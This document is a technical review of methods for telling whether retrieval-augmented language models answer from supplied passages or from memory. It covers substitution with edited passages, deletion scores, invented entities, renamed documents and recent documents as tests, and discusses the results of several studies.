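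In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the program labelled the answer contextual and the students thought it came from memory. Fifteen of those 18 answers followed the passage while objecting to it. Abbas and colleagues think the students read a plainly false answer as the model's own mistake, even when it repeated the passage. Whatever the reason, most of the disagreements were about how to classify answers that object to the passage they follow, and only five of the 116 labels were in doubt for other reasons.

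The 82.8% probably overstates the agreement across all of this model's answers, because half the sample was parametric but only 13.3% of the decided answers were. If the 116 answers were still evenly split, the students accepted about 56 of 58 parametric labels and 40 of 58 contextual ones. Weighting these shares by how common each label is gives an agreement of about 73%. The other models disputed the passages far less, so their labels may be more reliable, but nobody has checked them this way since the program was corrected to edit titles. The students also had no more access than the program to where a value really came from, so their agreement shows only that the labels match how people read the answers.

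### Deletion and substitution on the same claims

With these labels, Abbas and colleagues could test whether deletion scores agree with substitution. If the passages contributed little to an answer from memory, deleting them should lower its probability less than it would for a contextual answer. The table gives the AUROC of four signals across the six models. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

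| Signal | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change at the disputed word when all passages are removed | 0.697 | 0.877 | 0.788 |
| Change over the whole sentence when all passages are removed | 0.619 | 0.751 | 0.699 |
| Leave-one-out, highest score of any passage | 0.541 | 0.667 | 0.613 |
| Entailment check | 0.452 | 0.553 | 0.514 |

The researchers also ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B with 64 deletions per claim. ContextCite scored 0.507, with an interval from 0.413 to 0.605, so it was indistinguishable from guessing. Leave-one-out scored 0.541 on the same claims.

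Leave-one-out can understate a passage's influence here, because other passages may state the same date and because the word that gives the date is only a small part of the sentence being scored. Removing all the passages solves the first problem, and measuring only at the disputed word solves the second. The signal in the top row does both by comparing the model's uncertainty at that word with and without the passages.

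The best detector is a form of deletion, and it works mainly by testing what the model knows without the passages. The model's uncertainty at the disputed word reached an AUROC of 0.607 to 0.833 without any passages, but with the passages present it was no better than guessing on five of the six models. A model can give a parametric answer only if it knows the original value, and that knowledge also hides the effect of deletion. Low deletion scores therefore predict parametric answers because both result from what the model knows, and the detector is much weaker among claims the model already knew.

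Entailment checking uses a separate program to judge whether a passage supports a claim. After the edit, none of the 35 passages or sets of passages that Qwen2.5-7B cited for its parametric claims contained the original value, yet on average the program rated these claims as better supported than the contextual ones, at 0.329 against 0.214. Abbas and colleagues argue that entailment checking fails because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote. That may happen in ordinary use, but it can't explain this result, because the cited passages contradicted the claims. More likely, changing a number in an otherwise matching passage barely affects the program's score. Three other entailment models did no better, but a checker that compared the dates would have caught these cases.

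An AUROC of 0.79 is also too low to act on when parametric claims are rare. Abbas and colleagues considered a system that flags suspicious citations for the reader. If missing a parametric claim is c times as bad as wrongly flagging a sound one, a flag is worthwhile only when its chance of being right exceeds 1/(1 + c). If the two errors are equally bad, this threshold is 0.5. The highest precision they reached on the main questions was 0.45, meaning 55 of every 100 flags would have been wrong. If a missed claim is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.25 and flagging can help, but the benefit was small for most models.

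In these tests, the detector was also given the word to examine. In practice it would have to score every number in the answer and take the most suspicious one. On Qwen2.5-7B this lowered the AUROC from 0.760 to 0.668, and the disputed number was the most suspicious in only 51% of answers, compared with 26% by chance.

### Whether substitution is the right standard

The labels in this comparison come from substitution, so an AUROC measures how well another method predicts what a model does when the passage contradicts its memory. A low AUROC for leave-one-out shows that deletion and substitution disagree, but not which is right about the model's answer to the unedited passage.

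Deletion and substitution can give different results even when both work perfectly. In the earlier invented example, deleting the passage about Berlin changed the log-probability of "Berlin" by only 0.075. If the model then answers "Hamburg" to the edited passage, substitution labels the answer contextual. Both results are correct, because the model did not need the passage but would follow it if it conflicted with the model's memory. Neither test shows whether the model took "Berlin" from the passage or from memory when both were available.

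Substitution can also mislabel a model that does use its passages. A model might copy "Berlin" from the original passage but reject "Hamburg" in the edited one because it conflicts with the model's memory. The test would count the answer as parametric, although the model copied its original answer from the passage. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say their rate is closer to a measure of resistance to contradicting evidence than of where answers come from in general. Ju and colleagues claim that only a passage that contradicts the model's memory can distinguish following the context from agreeing with it. That is a good reason to use contradictions, but the contradiction may itself change what the model does.

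A fairer contest between the two methods would need claims whose source is known independently of both.

### Larger and closed models

The largest model Abbas and colleagues tested has 14.8 billion parameters. They excluded closed models because their detectors need token probabilities both with and without the passages, which providers do not expose. But the labels require only the printed answers, so a tester could measure the rate on any commercial model. No published study appears to have done this with edited retrieved passages on a closed or much larger model from 2026.

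The nearest figures for closed models come from Jeripity Venkata, who put a single false sentence, such as "The director of *Supercock* is David Nutter", before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Without the sentence, the three had answered only 52%, 62% and 46% of the questions correctly, so they had no correct memory to use for the rest. But they still gave the false answer at least 97% of the time for the most-viewed third of the subjects, where they should know more, which suggests that they rarely fall back on memory. One assertive sentence before a short question is much simpler than five retrieved passages, so these rates can't replace the missing measurement.

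The instruction also changed the result. Jeripity Venkata repeated 100 of the questions with the same false sentences. When instructed to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer every time. When instructed to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6% of the time, Claude 8% and Gemini 12%.

Wording can have a similar effect in open models without any explicit instruction. The largest model that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, gave the remembered capital 2.1% of the time when a false statement was followed by a prompt in question-and-answer form. It did so 95.2% of the time when the same statement was followed by "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name for the model to complete. The parametric rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a tester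 who wants to know how a deployed system behaves should edit the passages but leave the system's own prompt unchanged.

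## How unnatural or implausible edits distort the result

An edited passage should differ from the original in only one fact, but the edit also makes the text odd. An article that names Hamburg as the capital of Germany may still say that the capital stands on the Spree and that a wall once divided it. The claim itself is also much stranger than a misprinted date or an outdated population figure. A model that relies on ordinary passages may reject this one because it is odd, and the test will then count its answer as parametric. Some edits bias the result in the opposite direction, because a passage that a language model writes from scratch can be more persuasive than the text it replaces.

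### Substitution distance

Substitution distance is how far the false value lies from the true one. The rates given earlier for six open models come from tests in which Abbas and colleagues moved years by 18 to 40 years. They also tested two of the models with smaller and larger changes. The table gives parametric answers as a share of all decided answers, with 95% intervals.

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
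|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% (3.0–6.8) | 8.5% (6.3–11.3) |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% (6.0–11.2) | 13.3% (10.4–16.9) |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% (12.9–20.3) | 17.6% (14.2–21.5) |

For the smaller model, the rate at the largest distance is about three and a half times the rate at the smallest. But the model wrote its original answers before anyone edited the passages, so the source of those answers can't depend on the size of a later edit. The rate must partly measure how readily the model rejects an implausible date. Because rejecting an impossible date is good judgement, Abbas and colleagues treat the rate at the smallest distance as the closest to a measure of provenance.

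How far an edit moves the year also affects comparisons between models. The larger model's rate is 1.85 times the smaller one's when edits move the year by 2 to 5, but only 1.08 times when they move it by 120 to 200.

A reader who weighs a passage against memory would behave in much the same way. Suppose memory says that a bridge opened in year v and the passage says v′. The reader should judge the odds of v′ over v as

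[p(v′) / p(v)] × [P(passage says v′, if v′ is true) / P(passage says v′, if v is true)]

The first ratio comes from memory, and the second reflects how far the reader trusts the source.

In an invented example, passages give the right year 95% of the time, and a wrong year is equally likely to be any of 400 others. Each wrong year then has a probability of 0.05/400, or 0.000125, so a passage is 0.95/0.000125, or 7,600, times as likely to state a particular year if that year is right than if it is wrong. Without a passage, the model gives 1932 a probability of 0.70, 1934 a probability of 0.05 and 1782 a probability of one in a million. If the passage says 1934, the odds are about 540 to 1 in favour of 1934 over 1932, and the model should answer 1934. If the passage says 1782, the odds are about 90 to 1 in favour of 1932, and the model should answer 1932. The model takes the passage into account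 both times and trusts the source equally, yet the test labels the first answer contextual and the second parametric.

A language model may not do this calculation, but older results fit both ratios. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) edited passages for 1,294 questions and tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus. They multiplied drug doses, sports records and figures from the news by factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century. For names, they had a language model make slight, significant and comical changes, turning Bob Green into Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle and Blob Lawnface.

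The models adopted the passage's value less often the further it was from their closed-book answer, and the more confident they were in that answer. For every 10-point rise in the probability of the closed-book answer, the adoption rate fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject. The 2026 results for the Qwen models show a similar effect of distance, although Abbas and colleagues measured distance from the passage's original value, while Wu and colleagues measured it from the model's closed-book answer.

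The average result of a test depends on how far the edited values are from the correct ones. When GPT-4o's closed-book answer was right and the passage was wrong, it gave the passage's value 60.8% of the time and its own 32.7%. Those figures combine doses that were 20% too high with doses that were ten times too high. Without the tenfold errors, GPT-4o would probably have followed the passages more often.

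Numerical distance is also only a rough guide to how implausible a value is. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine as 20 mg without a passage. It adopted a passage's figure of 45 mg but not one of 12 mg, although 12 is closer to 20 both as a difference and as a ratio.

A better measure is the probability that the model gives the false value when it sees only the question. If the model remembers only that a bridge opened in the early 1930s, it might give 1932 a probability of 0.12 and 1934 a probability of 0.10. Changing 1932 to 1934 then barely contradicts its memory, so a contextual answer is weak evidence of which source it prefers. The parametric rate can therefore underestimate how often a model prefers its memory when changes are small, and overestimate it when they are large. Before using a small change, the tester should check that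 the model clearly favours the original value without the passage.

Names have no natural scale of distance, and replacing one with a random name of the same type can produce an absurd statement. Jeripity Venkata drew false answers at random from the same category of fact. One made Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Another made John Farrow, a film director who died in 1963, the director of *Breaking Bad*, a series that first aired in 2008. Llama 4 Maverick resisted 60 of the false statements, mostly in cases where it had known the right answer, but a minority were impossible pairings like these.

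As a check, Jeripity Venkata dropped all 60 questions from the later experiment, in which the model answered each question before reading the contradiction. The association between a subject's fame and Llama's resistance fell from 0.338 to 0.156, on a scale where 1 is the strongest. Dropping all 60 overcorrects, because most were probably cases of real resistance. A tester can avoid the problem by choosing replacements from the same period, country and profession as the original.

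### Swapped words and rewritten passages

Replacing an answer with a plausible alternative can still leave the surrounding passage incoherent. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that this incoherence made models seem more likely to stick to their own answers than they are. They asked eight models questions without any passage and had each model write out the background to its answer. They then produced two kinds of passage that contradicted those answers.

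The first kind of passage was the tested model's own background text, with the answer replaced by a random entity of the same type. The second was a new passage that ChatGPT wrote to support a false answer it was given. The tested model then read the passage and chose among its remembered answer, the false one and "uncertain".

The models mostly stuck to their remembered answers when given the swapped text. One passage named London as the capital of the United States but still mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." The effect was strongest in the three closed models, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Within the Llama 2 and Vicuna families, the larger model stuck to its remembered answer more often than the smaller one, and Xie and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to incoherent text.

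The rewritten passages had the opposite effect. When the models read two that supported the false answer, the memorization ratio on PopQA questions was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for PaLM 2. For the five open models it was between 1.7% and 4.6%.

Jeripity Venkata uses this contrast to explain why Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models tended to keep the answers they had already learned, while Xie and colleagues found in 2023 that models tended to follow the passage. The explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used different models and question formats, and Jeripity Venkata's experiments did not vary how coherent the text was. The comparison within Xie and colleagues' study is better evidence because it uses the same models and source of questions.

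Even there, the two kinds of passage differed in more than coherence. The swapped text began as the model's own explanation of why the true answer was right, so it kept all the other supporting details the model had produced from memory. A passage from a search engine might contain fewer clues to the true answer. The researchers also replaced only exact matches of the answer, so other forms of the name could remain.

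The rewritten text added evidence for the false answer, which a swap does not do. One question asked for the capital of the Kingdom of France. ChatGPT's false passage named Néma, a town in Mauritania, and claimed as support that the French government's official website listed it as the capital and that the royal palace stood there. The passage is fluent and coherent, but its claim is absurd.

Supporting detail can strongly affect which answer a model chooses when it sees passages for both. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one passage for the answer it remembered and one for a false answer, and it chose the false answer 56.7% of the time. When they cut the false passage down to the bare answer, the rate fell to 18.8%. Cutting the other passage in the same way made almost no difference. A model may therefore follow a rewritten passage partly because it gives supporting detail for the false value,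 while the sentence it replaces may only have mentioned the true one.

Language models may also favour text that a language model wrote. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024), researchers gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models a retrieved Wikipedia passage and a generated passage of about the same length, only one of which led to the correct answer. The models answered 71% to 95% of the questions correctly when that was the generated passage. When it was the retrieved passage, they answered only 15% to 22% correctly, although each model had answered all of these questions correctly when it read the retrieved passage alone.

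The researchers report that the preference for generated passages persisted even when a passage disagreed with the model's memory, so it can't be explained only by the model holding the same wrong belief when it writes and when it reads. They attribute the preference to two other causes. Generated passages resemble the question more closely, and they are complete, whereas retrieval systems cut documents into pieces of about 100 words that may begin or end mid-thought.

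The experiment used models from 2023 and gave them two competing passages, so its figures do not apply directly to a test with a single rewritten passage. They matter most when a tester rewrites one retrieved passage and leaves the others unchanged. The model may then favor the rewritten passage because of its style, in which case the test will overstate how closely the model follows retrieved text.

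In a fairer design, the same language model writes both passages, one with the true value and one with the false value. The instructions and length are the same, so the passages are alike in style and completeness. The tester can then compare how often the tested model gives the value in each passage. However, the result applies to generated text, and real retrieved passages may be harder to read.

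A less drastic method hides the answer in the original passage and has a language model fill the gap. Shaier and colleagues did this with DistilBERT, a small model trained to predict missing words. They generated ten candidates for each gap and dropped any identical to the original. The results fit the sentence better than a random entity would. According to earlier work they survey, ordinary substitution can damage a passage's grammar. But dropping only exact matches is a weak filter because the model may well suggest a synonym or another correct answer, so the tester has to check that the new value is false.

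### Models that object to the edit

A model can notice an edit and still repeat it. A quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's answers were disputed answers, described earlier, which repeat the false date but object to it, so the larger model can detect the edit. Almost none of Qwen2.5-7B's answers were disputed.

Such objections increase with substitution distance. Abbas and colleagues counted 43 from the larger model when they moved the years by 2 to 5, 140 at 18 to 40 and 193 at 120 to 200. They label these answers contextual, which lowers the larger model's parametric rate, most of all at the greatest distance. This may partly explain why the two models' rates converge there.

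The larger model still objected in 7.9% of its answers when the years moved by 2 to 5, which never produced an impossible date, so it was not merely spotting impossible dates. At the middle distance, the program's upper limit of 2029 turned some recent years into future ones. But 2029 was the year in question in 20% of the objections and 15.8% of all cases, a difference that chance could explain.

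The counting method might also have favoured this model. Abbas and colleagues wrote their list of objecting phrases after reading its answers, so the list could miss objections that other models word differently. They therefore ran a check that does not use the list. Among the undecided answers, 58% of the larger model's contained both the true and the false value, compared with 16% of the smaller model's. The gap is smaller by this measure but still large.

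They describe the ability as appearing at a threshold between 7 and 14 billion parameters, but only one model in the study is above that threshold, so the result does not establish that larger models in general object more. How strongly a model resists a wrong passage also depends on more than what it knows. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o and Claude Opus were almost equally accurate without passages, at 46.7% and 46.3%. But when their memory was right and the passage was wrong, Claude Opus kept its own answer 58.5% of the time and GPT-4o only 32.7%.

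Evidence on newer models is mixed. In Jeripity Venkata's test, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always repeated a single false sentence. Some of those answers could also have disputed it, because the program scored answers by searching for the names and had no separate class for answers that repeated the false name while disputing it. The result therefore may not mean that strong models rarely notice or object to false text.

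Strong models can also be misled by plausible falsehoods. *Task Matters* (Jeripity Venkata) found that GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that call for the model's own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the context contained a highly plausible contradiction. A model that reliably detects an impossible date may therefore still accept a believable one. Neither study counted how often a frontier model objects to edited passages from a retrieval system, so a tester can't tell whether a model with a low parametric rate trusted the passage or followed it despite doubting it.

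A tester who separately counts answers that dispute the passage should write the rules for identifying them before reading any output, and apply the same rules to answers based on unedited passages. If the model disputes 5% of the unedited passages, a 7% rate on edited ones is weak evidence that it detected the edits.

### Real documents that contradict the model

Real passages also contradict a model's memory, most obviously when the memory is wrong. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) examines these conflicts, which are a useful comparison for synthetic tests because the passages contain no edits for the model to detect.

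Wu and colleagues' data allow a rough version of this comparison. For some questions, the closed-book answer was right and an edit had made the passage wrong. For others, the closed-book answer was wrong and the passage was right. The table gives the memorization ratio for each group, calculated from their published rates.

| Model | False edited passage, correct memory | Correct passage, wrong memory |
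|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 65% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 52% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 4% |
| Llama 3 | 28% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 27% | 6% |

All six models were far more likely to replace their own answers when the passage was correct. Results from the edited passages alone would overstate the models' tendency to keep their own answers by a factor of four to fifteen.

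The true factor is probably smaller, because the questions differ as well as the passages. Models are less confident in answers they get wrong, and they follow passages more when less confident. About a third of the questions GPT-4o got wrong concerned recent news. It could answer only 9% of the news questions without a passage, so many of its "remembered" answers must have been guesses.

But confidence is unlikely to explain the whole gap. GPT-4o followed the passage 90.3% of the time when the passage was right and 60.8% when it was wrong, a difference of 29.5 points. The steepest rate Wu and colleagues measured for any subject was 4.5 points for every 10-point change in confidence. At that rate, GPT-4o's average confidence would have to differ by about 66 points between the two groups to explain the whole gap. The size and strangeness of the edits probably account for much of the rest.

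Synthetic tests can also mislead about what makes a passage persuasive. Jeripity Venkata cites *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) for the finding that results from synthetic conflicts do not reliably carry over to real retrieval. For example, models in controlled experiments follow a passage more when it states its claim forcefully, but in real documents assertiveness has almost no correlation with use of the passage.

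Substitution tests also make every passage agree on the falsehood, whereas conflicting search results are usually split between different answers. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, took questions that earlier annotators had marked as unambiguous and collected up to ten Google results for each. Human annotators found more than one possible answer in the results for about 25% of the questions. These questions had 2.47 different answers on average, and only 29% of them had a single answer supported by at least half the results.

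The dataset's definition of conflict is broad, since it covers any two results that would lead a reader to different answers. Only one annotator judged each question, and a check of 50 examples found moderate agreement between the annotations and a researcher's judgements (a kappa of 0.615, where 1 is perfect). Even so, the dataset shows that natural conflicts are often between documents. A model that accepts a false date when all five edited passages repeat it might behave differently if two of the five gave the true date.

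### Worked examples, instructions and earlier answers

Prompt wording can strengthen or weaken the model's response to a strange passage. For example, the parametric rate for Qwen2.5-7B more than doubled when the prompt included four worked examples instead of none (p ≈ 0.0003).

Abbas and colleagues' explanation, that examples lead the model to make more citable claims, is incomplete. Extra claims would add both parametric and contextual answers, so the rate of parametric answers would rise only if the extra claims came disproportionately from memory. Another possibility is that the worked examples pair true answers with ordinary passages, which might teach the model that a good answer is a true one. Examples based on edited passages would test this idea, but they could also teach the model to repeat falsehoods. Abbas and colleagues recommend keeping the number of examples fixed, and a tester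 studying a deployed system should use the examples the system already has.

Instructions can also change how much a model relies on its own knowledge. Wu and colleagues compared a strict prompt, which told GPT-4 to rely only on the context, with a loose one that told it to use reasonable judgement. Under the loose prompt, the model followed the passages less often, and the rate at which it followed them fell more steeply as its confidence in its own answer rose. A loose prompt will therefore tend to make the rate of answers from memory depend more on what the model knows, and probably on how implausible the edit is.

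The closed-book test can itself distort the result if the tester runs it in the same conversation as the edited passage. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time when it saw the false sentence without answering first, but 85.1% of the time when it answered first and read the contradiction in the next turn. For GPT-5.5, the rate fell from 98.4% to 84.0%. Part of the drop may be due to the second prompt, which announced that a new source disagreed. But GPT-5.5's rate was still 98.2% when a single prompt merely told it what it had said before, so it seems to matter that the model gave the answer itself. Running the closed-book questions in separate sessions avoids this problem.

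### Controls and their costs

The alias swap described earlier requires one extra run per question and works only when the answer has a second name. For an answer without one, such as a year, the tester can keep the true year and reword the rest of the sentence. Neither control detects the effect of implausibility, because both leave the passage true.

Testing several distances reveals implausibility, but it requires one more run per question for each distance. The tester should use the same questions throughout so she can count the answers that change label. If Abbas and colleagues had the same decided claims at every distance, at least 11.7% of those from Qwen2.5-7B were contextual after the smallest edits and parametric after the largest. The labels for these claims depend on the edit at least as much as on the model.

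Small distances also require larger samples, because they produce fewer parametric answers. At the smallest distance, the two Qwen models had rates of 4.6% and 8.5%. A tester needs about 630 decided answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Abbas and colleagues had 426 and 420 at their default distance.

Rewritten passages take more work than extra runs, because the tester has to check them and discard the failures. Xie and colleagues used an entailment model to confirm that each passage supported its answer. They checked 200 cases by hand and found the entailment model right in 99% of them. They also showed each tested model its own background text and dropped the question if the model's answer changed, reasoning that the answer was not stable.

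These checks left 56% of the 14,267 questions for ChatGPT (7,947) and only 27% for the largest Vicuna model (3,787). The models answered different sets of questions, so comparisons between them are less reliable. The checks also tend to keep questions for which ChatGPT could write a convincing falsehood, so they probably raise the rate at which models follow the passage.

Some faulty items still remained. Xie and colleagues read 50 cases in which a model kept its own answer despite a rewritten passage. In 34 of them, the cause was an ambiguous passage, a commonsense fact that no passage could plausibly contradict, or a question that gave away its answer. A tester who reports a low parametric rate should read the parametric cases individually, since a few dozen faulty items can make up most of them.

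## Testing with facts the model cannot know

The passage about dinner in Oslo had a high ablation score because its figure came from a private handbook, so the model could not have learned it in training. A tester can get the same effect by asking only about facts the model has never seen. Unlike substitution, this method does not contradict the model's memory, because the model has no remembered answer. Without the passage, the model gives the answer a low probability, so deleting the passage can again show whether the model used it. A score near zero then usually means that another passage repeats the fact or that the model failed to use this one.

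### Invented people and places

Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, compared familiar and invented subjects. They took 50 simple questions that ChatGPT answered correctly from memory and used its answers as one-sentence passages. They derived a contradicting set and an imaginary set from this supported set and checked every item by hand.

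| Set | Passage | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights. | What did Mary Wollstonecraft fight for? |
| Contradicting | Mary Wollstonecraft fought for immigrants' rights. | What did Mary Wollstonecraft fight for? |
| Imaginary | The Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | What did the Zogloxians fight for? |

GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral all scored close to 100% on the supported set and almost as well on the imaginary one. On the contradicting set, GPT-3.5 fell below 70% with both prompts, and GPT-4 did so with one of the two. GPT-3.5 could evidently read such sentences, so its trouble came from the contradiction. In 93% of the errors on contradicting sentences, the model declined to answer, and in the other 7% it gave the remembered fact.

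Basmov and colleagues then rewrote each passage so that it no longer answered the question. In one version, the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights if their society had been progressive. This does not state what they actually fought for, so the model should reply that the text gives no answer. Most models handled plain negation, but all did much worse on conditionals and on verbs such as "might have". In about 95% of ChatGPT's errors on the rewritten passages, it treated the sentence as a statement of fact. Since the Zogloxians don't exist, these must be reading errors.

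The same rewrites gave different results for familiar subjects. Most models did worst on hypothetical sentences that contained the answer they remembered, because they tended to repeat it. They did best on hypothetical sentences that contradicted their memory, because the contradiction often made them decline to answer, which happened to be correct. Both results therefore depend on memory as well as reading. The test sets are small, the passages are very short, and the models date from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the three-way comparison would work for any model.

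An invented name is useful only if it is new. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, asked a language model to write new questions, passages and answers using entirely different entities and facts. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still answered between 18% and 53% of the questions without the passages. One question asked for the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*, a well-known film. Another concerned a made-up band called The Echoes, with a guitarist named Alex Chen, but the model named Vic Briggs instead, whom it associated with a real band of that name, creating an accidental knowledge conflict. Searching the web for every invented name would catch most such cases.

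### Real and invented versions of the same documents

A low score on invented facts is ambiguous, because the questions may simply be hard. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, therefore built two matching collections of more than 6,000 documents, one with real names and one with invented names.

The researchers started from connected facts in Wikidata and gave every named person, place and organisation a new name of the same kind. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent. Toronto became Metrovale, so the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. They also moved every date by 39 years, which preserves the order of events and the intervals between them. A language model then wrote each document with the invented names, and a later step put the real names back. The invented names came first because a model writing about Austria might add something about Vienna from its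 training, which contained nothing about an invented country.

Each of the 1,200 questions also has two versions and requires facts from several documents. For example, one version asks who Ryan Reynolds's birth city was named after, and the other asks the same about Derek Veylan. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 without any documents and with ten documents that include all the necessary ones.

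| Model | No documents, real names | No documents, invented names | Ten documents, real names | Ten documents, invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6 | 0.2 | 88.1 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.4 | 0.6 | 75.4 | 80.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.1 | 1.6 | 66.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.6 | 1.8 | 73.6 | 82.8 |

The documents raise GPT-5-mini's score by 66.5 points when they use real names and 89.9 points when they use invented ones, although its score with the documents is about the same in both versions. For gpt-oss-120b, the gains are 52 and 81 points. Testing deletion only on the real documents would understate how much these models can get from a document by roughly a quarter to a third.

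When they had the documents, all four models did at least as well with invented names as with real ones. Gu and colleagues suggest that memory was no longer distracting the models. The scoring may also have contributed, because F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the expected one. A model may write a real name in a remembered form that differs from the expected answer, but it can only copy an invented name from the text.

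The result reversed when the models depended on a search program to find the documents. GPT-5-mini then scored 49.8 with real names and 24.4 with invented ones. The program, which uses a language model to index the documents, placed 56% of the necessary documents among its top five results in the real version but only 45% in the invented one. A test of whether a model reads its passages should therefore supply the same passages in both versions, so that differences in search results don't affect the scores.

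### Renaming real documents

Renaming the entities in existing documents takes less work than writing new ones, and keeps the text closer to what a retrieval system would supply. But the surrounding details can still reveal the original entity. If an article says that a singer named Tom Ferrant won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature, a model can work out that he is Bob Dylan. If the article also keeps Dylan's year of birth, the model can give that year from memory, so a correct answer doesn't show that it used the passage.

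Gu and colleagues list several ways a model can recognise the real subject behind an invented name. Renaming Tokyo as "Torioka" still suggests Japan. A renamed mountain can be identified as Everest if its height is given as 8,848 metres. The name of the element einsteinium reveals the scientist it honours, even if he has been renamed. The team left out measurements and population figures, and removed pages where a term like einsteinium revealed the subject. They then told GPT-5-mini that the names were false, asked it to guess the real subject of each page, and discarded every page it identified. This check is strict because a model in the actual test isn't told that the names are false. It cost $188, about half the total for building the collections. A stronger model might still recognise pages that GPT-5-mini did not, so the tester should repeat the check with the model she is testing.

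Liu and colleagues automated renaming for three existing sets of questions. Their program, SeedRG, maps the chain of facts that leads to each answer, replaces every entity in the question, passage and answer with an unfamiliar one of the same type, and checks that the chain's structure is unchanged. It then asks a model the new question three times without the passage and starts again if any reply contains the answer.

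GPT-5's accuracy without passages fell from 50% to 1.4% on HotpotQA, a question set that requires combining several facts. Claude's fell from 45.9% to 13.5%, and Gemini's from 31.1% to 4.1%. According to the abstract, the method reduces correct answers without passages by at least 78%, but the paper's results show a reduction of only 67% for Claude on WikiHop, another of the three sets. The gain from supplying the correct passage grew in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, as expected when prior knowledge no longer masks the passage's effect.

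But accuracy with the correct passage also fell in all nine. GPT-5 answered 83.8% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with the original passages and only 43.2% with the renamed ones. Memory may have been helping with the originals, or the replacements may have damaged the text. Unfamiliar names alone probably didn't cause the drop, because the models in Gu and colleagues' experiment handled documents written around invented names without such difficulty. Whether the text was damaged matters for deletion, because a passage too garbled to use gets a low ablation score even when nothing masks its effect. Testers should report accuracy with the passage alongside the gain.

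*ReSeek*'s benchmark, FictionalHot, changes facts as well as names. In the example *ReSeek* (2025) gives, Taylor Swift becomes Lila Starling, and GPT-5 writes new documents about her, with a new release date for an album. A model that recognizes Taylor Swift and answers from memory will give the true date, which the tester can detect as an error. If the documents kept the true date, the tester could not tell whether the model had used them or its memory.

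### Documents newer than the model

Testers can use recent documents without inventing or editing anything. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 questions that people wrote about facts published in the 90 days before the set was built, taken from sources such as film databases, sports results and earthquake records. Every search agent tested answered fewer than 2% of them without searching. On BrowseComp, an older set of difficult search questions, one agent answered 44.5% without searching.

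The main difficulty is that a model may know facts newer than its published cut-off date. A developer may publish a date that covers the bulk of the training text, then continue training the model on newer material. According to *LiveBrowseComp*, prominent events can enter a model within days through such training, so its builders kept only obscure events. A tester who relies on a published cut-off date should choose facts from some time after it and avoid major news.

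Some facts are also known before the event happens. A model trained in 2025 can name the host of the 2028 Summer Olympics, although every report of the Games will be newer than the model. A recent document can thus contain a fact the model already knows. The *LiveBrowseComp* reviewers therefore looked for older evidence that could replace each recent page, and dropped a question if they could replace all of its recent pages.

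Any fixed set of questions eventually becomes useless for this purpose, because developers train new models on newer text. Gu and colleagues give the example of MuSiQue, a 2021 dataset designed so that models could not answer its questions without the supplied text. Llama 3.3 70B now reaches an F1 score of over 26 on it with no documents. Invented facts can also enter training data once someone publishes them. *FictionalQA* (2025) cites evidence that even small amounts of test material in the training data, including reworded copies, can inflate a model's scores. The remedy is to generate new names or collect new documents for each round of testing, and to repeat the closed-book check whenever the model changes.

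### Lucky guesses and weak filters

Even on SeedRG's renamed questions, Claude answered 10 of the 74 from HotpotQA correctly without the passage. One reason may be that the filter was weak, since SeedRG ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model than the three that Liu and colleagues tested. Those three may be able to answer questions that GPT-4o-mini cannot.

Three attempts are also too few. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each attempt, it gets all three wrong with probability (1 − p)³. At p = 0.3, that probability is 34%, and it takes nine attempts to bring it below 5%.

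The model can also answer correctly by guessing from the question itself, and renaming cannot prevent this. The table uses invented probabilities to show how much a guess limits the ablation score.

| Question | Probability of guessing correctly | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality, when the surname suggests it | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Yes or no | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Nationality, with no clue | 0.10 | 2.30 |
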